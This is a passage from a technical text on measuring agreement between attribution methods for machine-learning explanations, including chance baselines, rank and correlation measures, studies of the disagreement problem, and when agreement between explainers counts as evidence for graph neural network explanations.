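| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring inputs that two explanations have in common. The ranking usually ignores signs, so −6 ranks above 5. With $k = 3$, if one explanation's top edges are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are 1, 5 and 6, the overlap is one third. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either list, which gives one fifth. Sign agreement counts a shared input only if both explanations give it the same sign.

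Rank correlation compares the whole order. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each input, and Kendall's $\tau$ counts the pairs of inputs that both explainers put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity use the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ themselves, and differ only in that Pearson first subtracts each explainer's average score:

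$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}, \qquad \cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Multiplying all of one explainer's scores by a positive constant changes neither. He and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly for this reason, since some of the masks they compared do not run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
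|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 33% | 100% |
| Sign agreement in the top 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Spearman, ignoring signs | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Kendall, ignoring signs | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| Pearson | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | −0.32 |

A is closer to C by the first four measures and closer to B by the last two. A and B give edge 1 far more importance than the rest but order the five minor edges differently. A and C have the same order, but the most important edge supports the prediction in only one of them.

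Smaller choices also change the measured agreement. With $k = 1$ instead of 3, the overlap between A and B is 100%. If the ranking takes signs into account, the Spearman correlation between A and C falls from 1.00 to 0.14.

### Agreement by chance

If two explainers each select $k$ of $n$ inputs at random, each input selected by the first has a $k/n$ chance of also being selected by the second. Two random sets of 5 edges from 20 therefore share 25% of their edges on average, and two random sets of 4 from 6 share 67%.

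The spread around these averages differs as well. With 20 edges, random lists of five share three or more edges only 7% of the time. With six edges, lists of four always share at least two, and they share three or more 60% of the time. An overlap of 75% in the small graph is thus less remarkable than 60% in the larger one. One simple correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the most that could remain:

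$$\frac{\text{observed} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

The corrected overlap is 0.47 for the larger graph and 0.25 for the smaller.

The Spearman correlation between two random rankings is zero on average, but it varies widely from pair to pair. Its standard deviation for $n$ edges is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.45 for six edges and 0.23 for 20.

On graphs, the baseline $k/n$ can also be too low. SubgraphX returns only connected subgraphs, and GNNExplainer's final step keeps the connected piece around the target. If the target is at the end of a chain, only one connected subgraph of three edges contains it, so two explainers that must return such a subgraph will always agree. A fair baseline uses random subgraphs drawn under the same restrictions as the explainers.

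### Edges outside the computation graph

Any sound explainer gives a score of zero to edges outside the computation graph, so including those edges in the comparison can make two methods appear to agree when they completely disagree about the edges inside it.

Suppose only four of a graph's 20 edges can affect the prediction. One explainer scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both score the other 16 edges 0.

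| Measure | Four edges | All 20 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| Kendall, adjusted for ties | −1.00 | 0.83 |
| Pearson | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| Cosine | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0% | 0% |

The three correlations rise because both explainers rank the four relevant edges above the 16 irrelevant ones, which anyone could do knowing only the number of layers. Cosine similarity doesn't change, since zeros add nothing to its sums, but it is already fairly high because all the scores are positive. The overlap doesn't change either, but its chance level falls from 50% to 10%, so a positive overlap would look more impressive than it should.

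The problem is severe in large networks. In Cora, only about 159 edges were relevant to a typical prediction, so a correlation over the whole network would mostly compare edges that both methods score zero. The remedy is to compare scores only within the computation graph, or to report how similar each explanation is to a mask that keeps the whole computation graph. He et al. included such a mask in their infection experiment, where it kept everything within four steps of the target.

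### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers such as LIME and SHAP. Almost always, 22 of them ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree. Most said that explainers disagreed if their top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. But 24 of the 25 thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods. This is a reason to measure agreement by overlap or rank rather than by Pearson correlation.

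Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top $k$ features from two explainers: the share that overlap, the share with the same rank, the share with the same sign, and the share with the same rank and sign. The other two are Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order. They then compared six explainers on tabular, text and image data.

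One of the tables, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions and the researchers ran the other sampling methods until their scores settled. Some pairs consistently agreed, such as Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient consistently disagreed, as they did in the example with four bank accounts.

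Overlap and pair order gave somewhat higher values than the other measures on COMPAS, but their chance levels are also high. On average, two random choices of five features from seven share 71% of their features, and two random rankings put half of all pairs in the same order. The chance level for the share of features with the same rank is only 14%. It is the same for every $k$, so chance doesn't explain why this share fell as $k$ grew. The explainers agreed more about the top features than about those further down the list.

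The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a table with 20 features, where two random rankings would put the same feature at a given rank 5% of the time. On news sentences, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. The sentences had about 44 words each, so chance would produce about 2% agreement, and the observed agreement could reflect some real similarity. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

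In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two differed. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0%, often because of a method's theory or reputation, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve them, and two would measure fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

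### Rank correlation and its critics

By then, researchers studying language models had used agreement between methods to test whether attention weights could serve as explanations. These weights set how much each word contributes to a model's internal summary of a text. The researchers judged them by their rank correlation with established explainers.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether established explainers agreed with one another. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT scores inputs by how far the network's internal activity departs from its activity on a reference input. The Kendall correlation among these explainers averaged 0.27 overall, 0.43 for an older network that reads text in sequence and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. These averages leave out each SHAP approximation's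 comparison with the method it is built on, which would have raised them. The explainers' average correlation with attention was 0.17.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gave three reasons to stop using rank correlation as a test of quality. First, the explainers' rankings rarely correlate, so none is an obvious standard for the rest. Second, explanations that look alike can have unrelated rankings. In one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet their average correlation was 0.01. Third, nobody has shown that a single ideal ranking exists.

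The first reason is the weakest, since one explainer could be accurate even if the others were not. The second applies to Kendall's measure but not to agreement in general. The third is the most serious, because two correct explanations can differ when they answer different questions.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, replied to the second point by recommending Pearson correlation. In their example, two explainers score the seven words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" at least 0.80 and every other word at most 0.06, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders. The six pairs that include "great" are in the same order and the other 15 are in opposite orders, so Kendall's correlation is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43, whereas Pearson's is 0.99.

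Pearson correlations were also higher than Kendall correlations on real data. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the sequential network, switching from Kendall to Pearson raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.54 on one set of film reviews and from 0.28 to 0.60 on another. But the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of $\tau$ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so 0.35 corresponds to 0.52 and 0.28 to 0.43. Attribution scores may not be normally distributed, but this conversion roughly suggests that the change of scale accounts for nearly all of the first increase and almost half of the second. For DistilBERT, the Pearson correlation between the same two explainers was still only 0.20 to 0.27. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson correlation and reported results similar to Kendall's.

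Jukić and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the model, retraining the sequential network with a penalty that keeps its internal representations of different words distinct. On question classification, the average Pearson correlation between explainers rose from 0.52 to 0.98. On long film reviews, the same penalty lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64. The retrained models generally predicted about as well as the originals, so explainers can agree much more on one model than on another with similar accuracy.

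### Measurements on graph models

He and colleagues found a near-perfect match between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule, but they used a one-layer model suited to their theory. More recently, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that GNNExplainer's edge rankings for the same graph were often only weakly correlated between runs. They ran it five times on each graph with 100 optimisation steps, using GCN and attention-based GATv2 models, and changed only the random start of the mask. The model stayed fixed, unlike in Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's experiment, so these differences come from GNNExplainer. In a separate pilot with up to 1,600 steps, they found no number of steps at which they could certify that the ranking had settled.

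*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared the top six edges from five runs on Tree-Grid, one of GNNExplainer's original test sets. The average distance between runs was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. If this distance counts every edge that is in one list but not the other, as is usual, two GNNExplainer runs shared about 3.8 of their six edges on average, and two PGExplainer runs shared about 5.3. Adding a term that keeps the model's internal representation of the explanation close to that of the original graph reduced the distances to 2.21 for GNNExplainer and 0.13 for PGExplainer.

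Perfect agreement between runs can also be an artefact of sorting. In a symmetrical molecule such as benzene, all six ring bonds play the same role, so an explainer that respects the symmetry gives them equal scores. A list of the top three must leave out bonds that are just as important as those it includes. For such cases, *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reported a Jaccard overlap between runs of 1.00 when the software broke ties by the order in which it stored the edges, but 0.80 when it broke them at random, although the scores were the same. Two explainers that share a tie-breaking rule can look more alike for the same reason. Symmetry accounted for only 0.4% of the pairs of GNNExplainer runs that returned different subgraphs, so it is not the main cause of that method's instability.

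Comparing two explainers on a GNN also requires a common unit. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses graphs whose nodes are recognisable chemical groups. It measures agreement within each molecule as the Spearman correlation between the Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer rankings of the groups. This avoids converting atom scores but leaves few items to rank. With four groups, 4 of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high in one out of six such molecules.

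Other studies measure agreement between models rather than explainers. *GRAFT* compared the 20 most important features for each class across four GNN architectures. The architectures shared about half of these features on two small networks of university web pages (0.53 and 0.51), but almost none on two networks of Wikipedia articles (0.06 and 0.04). *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared feature rankings across GNNs that were about equally good at interpreting street scenes. It used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no consensus to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.07 overall and 0.14 for correct predictions. Since $m$ random rankings have an expected W of $1/m$, 14 random rankings would be expected to give about 0.07. Low agreement between models is not evidence against the explainers, because models with similar accuracy may rely on different features.

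### Deciding whether a disagreement is substantive

Sarpong and Commey propose three checks before treating a disagreement as substantive. The analyst first confirms that both explainers explain the same output in the same units, then that they use the same value function and baseline, and finally that estimation error is too small to account for the difference.

The second check is easy to fail on a graph, because removing an edge can mean either deleting it or blocking the message it carries, a distinction made by Di Mauro and colleagues. Suppose a node averages the messages of three neighbours, each with a weight of one third. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, while blocking the two messages leaves it at one third. The two operations give identical results in GIN models, which sum the messages, but their results can differ in GCN and GATv2 models.

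To measure the consequences, Di Mauro and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for edges in two ways, one for each kind of removal. They then removed the top-ranked edges in each way and recorded how far the model's output fell. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking produced the larger fall when edges were removed in the way used to compute it. Some results changed when they measured the probability instead of the logit. The first check covers this choice, as well as the choice of what counts as one edge. Most GNN software stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, and when the researchers scored each pair as a single edge, the pattern held in all 11 combinations.

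This affects comparisons of GNNExplainer with GNNShap, a Shapley method. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, weakens messages after the model has set their weights, whereas GNNShap deletes edges. The two explainers may therefore disagree on a GCN even if both work perfectly, but this source of disagreement doesn't arise on a GIN.

A shared baseline can instead raise agreement between methods. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared explainers on models that detect attacks on computer networks. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, applied to the same neural network with the same rule for choosing a baseline, had rank correlations above 0.91 on three datasets. LIME and SHAP were also both applied to a single network, but their correlation was −0.137 on one of these datasets. The paper interprets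 the high correlations as a sign of consistent settings, not as an independent check that the explanations are correct.

When the value functions do differ, an analyst can sometimes find cases where the difference has no effect. *GRANITE* (2026) does this by dividing the data into regions where interactions or dependence between features have little influence. In the earlier model $2a + 3ab$, occlusion and SHAP disagree because of the joint term. Among cases where $b = 1$, the model is $5a$, and with a baseline of $a = 0$ both methods assign a score of 5 to $a$, but these explanations no longer describe the effect of changing $b$.

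The third check requires repeated runs. If two runs of explainer A have an average correlation of $r_{AA}$ and two runs of B have one of $r_{BB}$, and the noise in different runs is independent, then the correlation between a run of A and a run of B will on average be no higher than about

$$\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}$$

If GNNExplainer's runs correlate with each other at 0.3, even exact Shapley values should correlate with a single run at no more than 0.55. Averaging ten runs raises this limit to 0.90.

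Averaging can also change what the explanation means. In the model that flags an account if either of two neighbours is present, GNNExplainer limited to one edge may keep p in half of its runs and q in the other half. The average gives each neighbour a score of one half, which is its Shapley value. The two methods would appear to agree perfectly, although no single run of GNNExplainer produced those scores.

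Two methods that calculate Shapley values from the same value function would give identical scores if neither made errors, so any disagreement left after the first two checks is estimation error. The two SHAP approximations that Neely and colleagues compared are a likely example. On short film reviews, the Kendall correlation between them was 0.81 for the sequential network but only 0.04 for DistilBERT. If both are meant to estimate the same Shapley values, at least one was far off for DistilBERT. SHAP and GNNExplainer, by contrast, can still differ after passing all three checks, because SHAP divides credit among the inputs while GNNExplainer selects a part of the input that is sufficient for the prediction.

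## When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose GNNExplainer and SHAP both select the link to one account as the reason for a fraud prediction. The argument that this match confirms the explanation has four premises:

- The methods answer the same question about the model.
- Each method selects the right inputs more often than chance would.
- The methods make their errors independently.
- They agree more often than chance would make them agree.

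If all four hold, agreement is strong evidence, because independent methods seldom make the same mistake.

### What a second method adds

Let A be one of the inputs, and suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that A mattered to the prediction. Each method selects A with probability 0.8 if A mattered and 0.2 if it didn't. After one method selects A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A mattered}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

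If both methods select A and their errors are independent, 0.8² and 0.2² replace 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.94.

Suppose that in half of all cases a shared artefact, such as a tendency to favour well-connected nodes, makes both methods select A whether or not it mattered. In the other half they work as before. A single method then selects A with probability 0.9 if it mattered and 0.6 if it didn't, so one selection puts the probability that A mattered at 0.60. Both methods select A with probability 0.82 if it mattered and 0.52 if it didn't, so the second method's agreement raises that probability only to 0.61.

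Adding more methods with the same artefact doesn't help. If three of them select A, the probability that A matters is back to 0.60, and if ten do, it is 0.53. Ten methods that worked properly would all select A only 11% of the time even if it mattered, so a unanimous result is evidence of the artefact.

The starting probability of 0.5 is also high for a graph. If only 2 of 20 edges matter, the probability that any one edge matters starts at 0.1. Two independent selections then raise it to 0.64, but two selections with the shared artefact raise it only to 0.15.

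These numbers are only illustrative. To estimate real ones, researchers would need models where they already know which inputs mattered. They would also need to record how often two methods fail on the same case, since that can't be calculated from each method's accuracy alone.

### Do the methods answer the same question?

SHAP and GNNExplainer measure different things, so both can be right about the same input and still lead to a false conclusion. In the earlier model that flags an account if either of two neighbours is present, both methods may select neighbour p. An analyst might take this agreement to confirm that the prediction depended on p, although removing p alone would not change the prediction.

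Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight explanation methods all approximate the model with a linear model near the input being explained. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the fit. Plain gradients use inputs extremely close to the original. Integrated Gradients uses copies of the input scaled down all the way to zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch input features off and weight the resulting combinations differently.

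The model $f = x^2$ has a slope of 2 at $x = 1$, but its average slope between 0 and 1 is 1. Both numbers describe the model correctly, the first at a point and the second over an interval.

Han and colleagues turn this observation into a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible linear model. If the model being explained is linear, that worst error is zero and the theorem sets no meaningful limit. For any other model, asking for the best explanation makes sense only once the neighbourhood is specified.

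Agreement between two such methods suggests that the model behaves similarly close to the input and far from it, but doesn't confirm either score the way a repeated measurement would.

### Does each method do better than chance?

Agreement from a second method adds little evidence if that method is only slightly better than chance. Suppose it selects A with probability 0.55 if A mattered and 0.45 if it didn't. Its agreement then raises the probability that A mattered from 0.80 to 0.83. This is a realistic concern for graph models, since Nerini and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's edge rankings were only slightly better than random.

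*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline, a property also known as Shapley's efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

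The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near a case, for example whether raising a loan applicant's income would raise or lower the score. The user has only the attribution scores and must choose between two answers. Sensitivity and specificity are the lowest probabilities of a correct choice, over all the models for which one answer or the other is true. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

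$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches 1 without looking at the model.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, are rich enough to do this.

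Two models of a single input show how the proof works.

| Input | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of model 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give a score of 1 for both models, even though a small increase in the input raises the output of model 1 and lowers the output of model 2.

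Running both SHAP and Integrated Gradients gives a user no more information about the direction of the effect, because completeness forces the two methods to agree here. If a model has only one input feature, any complete method must return the output minus the baseline average. The same holds for each feature of a model that adds up separate functions of its features. Bilodeau and colleagues construct their counterexamples so that every complete and linear method gives the same score.

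The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simple family $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree on every model in this family. For $n = 2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, both give a score of $0.4a - 1$, while the true slope is $2a - 1$. The score and the slope have different signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

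They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tried to predict from the attribution scores either the direction of the change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

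The theorem covers only features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly apply to edges that are either present or absent. It also doesn't cover GNNExplainer, whose mask doesn't satisfy completeness. It describes the worst case within a large class of models, and it concerns local behaviour, which SHAP values don't measure. "Better than chance" therefore has no meaning until the analyst states what the scores are supposed to reveal.

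The same paper has a positive result for simply running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether varying one feature by up to $\delta$ can shift the output by at least $\varepsilon$, the user tries $n$ random values. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

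With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features need about 20,000 runs to give over 90%. A single edge has only two values to try, so one extra run shows whether deleting it changes the prediction.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other cases that the explained prediction alone would allow. SHAP values are informative in this sense for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients likewise become informative once the user knows that the model is smooth. Without a limit on how quickly the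 slope can change, the slope at one point doesn't constrain the output at other points. If the slope at a point is 2 and can't change by more than 1 per unit, increasing the input by 0.1 must raise the output by at least 0.195.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them can't make up for knowing nothing about the model's complexity. The work deals with tabular data, but it suggests that a practical step for graph models is to report the explanations with a measured limit on how sharply the model responds to changes in its input.

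### Shared calculations

Independence is the premise that applied studies most often take for granted. Many explainers with different names do much the same calculation.

Lundberg and Lee brought six earlier methods under one additive form. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula, and one of those, Quantitative Input Influence, has a sampling procedure nearly identical to that of another of the three. Lundberg and Lee also note that layer-wise relevance propagation is DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

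Gradient methods overlap even more. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that ε-LRP, the most common version of relevance propagation, equals Gradient × Input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and its nonlinear units output zero when their input is zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses the equivalence with Gradient × Input to derive ε-LRP from a common formula for fourteen methods.

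Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as these methods in a ReLU network without biases. Halving every input of such a network halves the output and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the average gradient on the path from zero equals the gradient at the end. In the one-unit network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, all four methods give $a$ a score of 6 and $b$ a score of −1. A study that ran all four would report perfect agreement, but this would be no more evidence than the result of one method.

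Biases make Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients give different attributions, though the two methods may still rank the inputs in the same order. For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b - 3)$ at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, Gradient × Input still gives 6 and −1, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 2.4 and −0.4.

Higgins and colleagues' results are consistent with this relationship. On their synthetic gene networks, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation placed almost the same share of attribution on the planted genes (0.93 and 0.92 for a hub with its neighbours, 0.78 and 0.77 for a cascade). Both ranked a single driver gene first in 70% of cases. Similar averages don't prove that the two methods gave the same scores to the same genes, and on real breast cancer data they differed considerably. Still, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between Integrated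 Gradients and a method that never uses gradients.

SHAP has less in common with GNNExplainer, whose masks are often close to what the positive-gradient rule gives. But both methods run the model on graphs that were not in its training data. If the model's outputs on those graphs are erratic, both methods can pick up the same erratic behavior.

### Shared biases

Methods with different formulas can still share a bias, and in a graph the most obvious cause is the number of links a node has. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* explains that more paths run through a hub, so a GNN passes more information through it. Explainers that score message-passing contributions will tend to rank hubs and well-known proteins highly, even when a less connected protein drives the disease.

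*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* describes a way to isolate this effect in P-NET, a neural network whose connections follow known biological relationships. The method replaces the real data with artificial inputs in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. Since all the features are equally informative, any differences in the importance scores must come from the network's structure. Some nodes still scored much higher than others, and the pattern was reproducible across 50 networks trained on these inputs.

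Agreement across 50 trained networks here reflected only how the nodes were connected, although it would normally look like strong support for a biological finding. Two explainers applied to such a network could agree on the same highly connected nodes for the same reason.

A high score for a hub can still be faithful to the model. Suppose a target node has three neighbours, each linked to the same hub, and the model sums messages. The hub's value reaches the target three times, while the value of a node linked to only one of the neighbours reaches it once. An explainer that gives the hub three times the credit describes the model correctly, but this doesn't show that the hub matters three times as much in the disease. Agreement between explainers can't separate the claim about the model from the claim about the disease, but comparing the scores with those from artificial inputs can show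 how much of a ranking the graph's structure would have produced anyway.

The published literature can similarly bias a graph. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that knowledge graphs contain more links for well-studied drugs and diseases. A model can learn this pattern, and every faithful explainer will then show it.

### Agreement and word preferences

The clearest argument for treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness comes from research on language models. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) appeal to reproducibility in science, where a finding is more likely to be correct if different methods confirm it. They write that two explainers with distinct designs but similar results "are likely similarly (un)faithful". If one explainer disagrees with the majority, they consider the majority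 more likely to be faithful. They add that some methods correlate by design, which makes it hard to choose a fair set for comparison.

The bracketed "un" matters. Similar results show that two methods probably stand or fall together, and something else has to show which.

Kamp and colleagues applied six explainers to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and looked at the four highest-scoring words or word pieces in each case. The explainers fell into two groups. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and a combination of the two often selected punctuation (roughly a tenth of their choices). LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients chose kinds of words closer to those that human annotators marked. Word preferences differed in 25 of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups and in none of the comparisons within them.

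The methods in the second group also agreed with one another more. Kamp and colleagues speculate that Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were among the less faithful methods. They may be right, but a shared preference for nouns would produce the same agreement, and resemblance to human choices is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. When Nerini and colleagues tested explainers directly against graph models, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient performed best. The models are too different for this result to refute the speculation, but it does show that agreement among most explainers can't replace a direct test.

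The experiment also shows that the last premise, agreement above chance, can depend on how agreement is measured. On Kamp and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 is complete disagreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of explainers averaged 0.61 with a flexible cut-off for important words, while random selections scored 0.54. When the researchers compared whole phrases, agreement rose to 0.69 and the random level to 0.57, so the margin over chance grew from 0.07 to 0.12. But on single words, Integrated Gradients never scored above 0.59 with any other method, while randomly shuffled versions of its own scores reached 0.60. Once the cut-off ignored negative scores, every method beat its random baseline. Whether an analyst finds agreement above chance may therefore depend on which cut-off they report. Even agreement far above chance satisfies only one premise, since a shared bias produces it as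 readily as accuracy does.

### Training and averaging for consensus

Researchers can also produce agreement on purpose. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on three tabular datasets, both to predict accurately and to make plain gradients and Integrated Gradients give similar scores. On new cases from a California housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%.

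The effect also appeared with explainers not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a table of electricity prices, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

Schwarzschild and colleagues state that better consensus "does not provide more interpretability to a model inherently". They consider consensus useful in practice as a sanity check, because the choice of explainer matters less when the explainers agree.

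They also checked whether the explainers had started to agree on meaningless rankings, by adding random features to the data and counting how often one appeared among the five highest scores. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with consensus training, compared with over 98% for random rankings. The explainers could still tell noise from signal, but the check doesn't show that they rank the real features correctly.

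Consensus training raised agreement partly by making the networks closer to linear, and different explainers have good reason to agree about a nearly linear model. Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because a standard penalty on large weights made the networks similarly linear and barely changed the agreement. As in Jukić and colleagues' experiment, the explainers stayed the same and only the model changed, so a study that trained for agreement can't also count that agreement as a finding about the explanations.

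Another way to reach a consensus is to average several explainers, but this cancels errors only if they point in different directions. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six ways of combining explainers on four synthetic datasets, each governed by a known rule with three or four relevant features. They used five models per dataset, for a total of 20 tests. Averaging the features' ranks identified the relevant ones in only 2 of the 20. The harmonic mean always failed, partly because one low score pulls the combined score close to zero. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.01 combine to 0.02. A new formula that accounts for the model's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction did best.

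The models themselves may have caused some of these failures. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, explained only 40% of the variation in one dataset, so it may not have used the relevant features at all. But the combining rule clearly mattered, since all six started from the same explanations.

### Exposing a specific error

The philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that we should trust a result more when several independent methods detect it, because such methods are unlikely to fail together. He also warned that a result can look robust when it isn't, because the methods only seem independent.

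Repeated results from one source can be stronger evidence than agreement between separate sources, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In a simplified version of their argument, each source has a 10% chance of being fully reliable, and otherwise selects A at random 20% of the time. If the prior probability that A matters is 0.5, it rises to 0.71 when two separate sources select A, and to 0.79 when one source selects A twice. An unreliable source would rarely select A twice, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable.

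This exception depends on unreliable reports varying from one occasion to the next. A deterministic explainer gives the same output every time, right or wrong, so running it twice doesn't qualify. A record of success on different models with known answers can raise trust in a single explainer, and may do so more than agreement with a second, untested explainer.

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives the most useful account for explainers. It argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. For example, when the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, they might have been alive. He ruled this out by observing the same motion in particles of inorganic matter, which repeating the observation with more pollen would not have done.

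For a graph model, this means naming a way the first explainer could be wrong and choosing a second method that would give a different result if the first were wrong in that way. The table gives some examples.

| Possible error | Method likely to repeat it | Method that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency gives an important input a score near zero because the output has levelled off | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients or occlusion |
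| GNNExplainer keeps an edge that affects the output only at partial strength | GNNExplainer with a new seed | GNNShap, which deletes edges completely |
| SHAP credits a feature because of impossible combinations of values | another estimate of the interventional average | SHAP with the conditional average |
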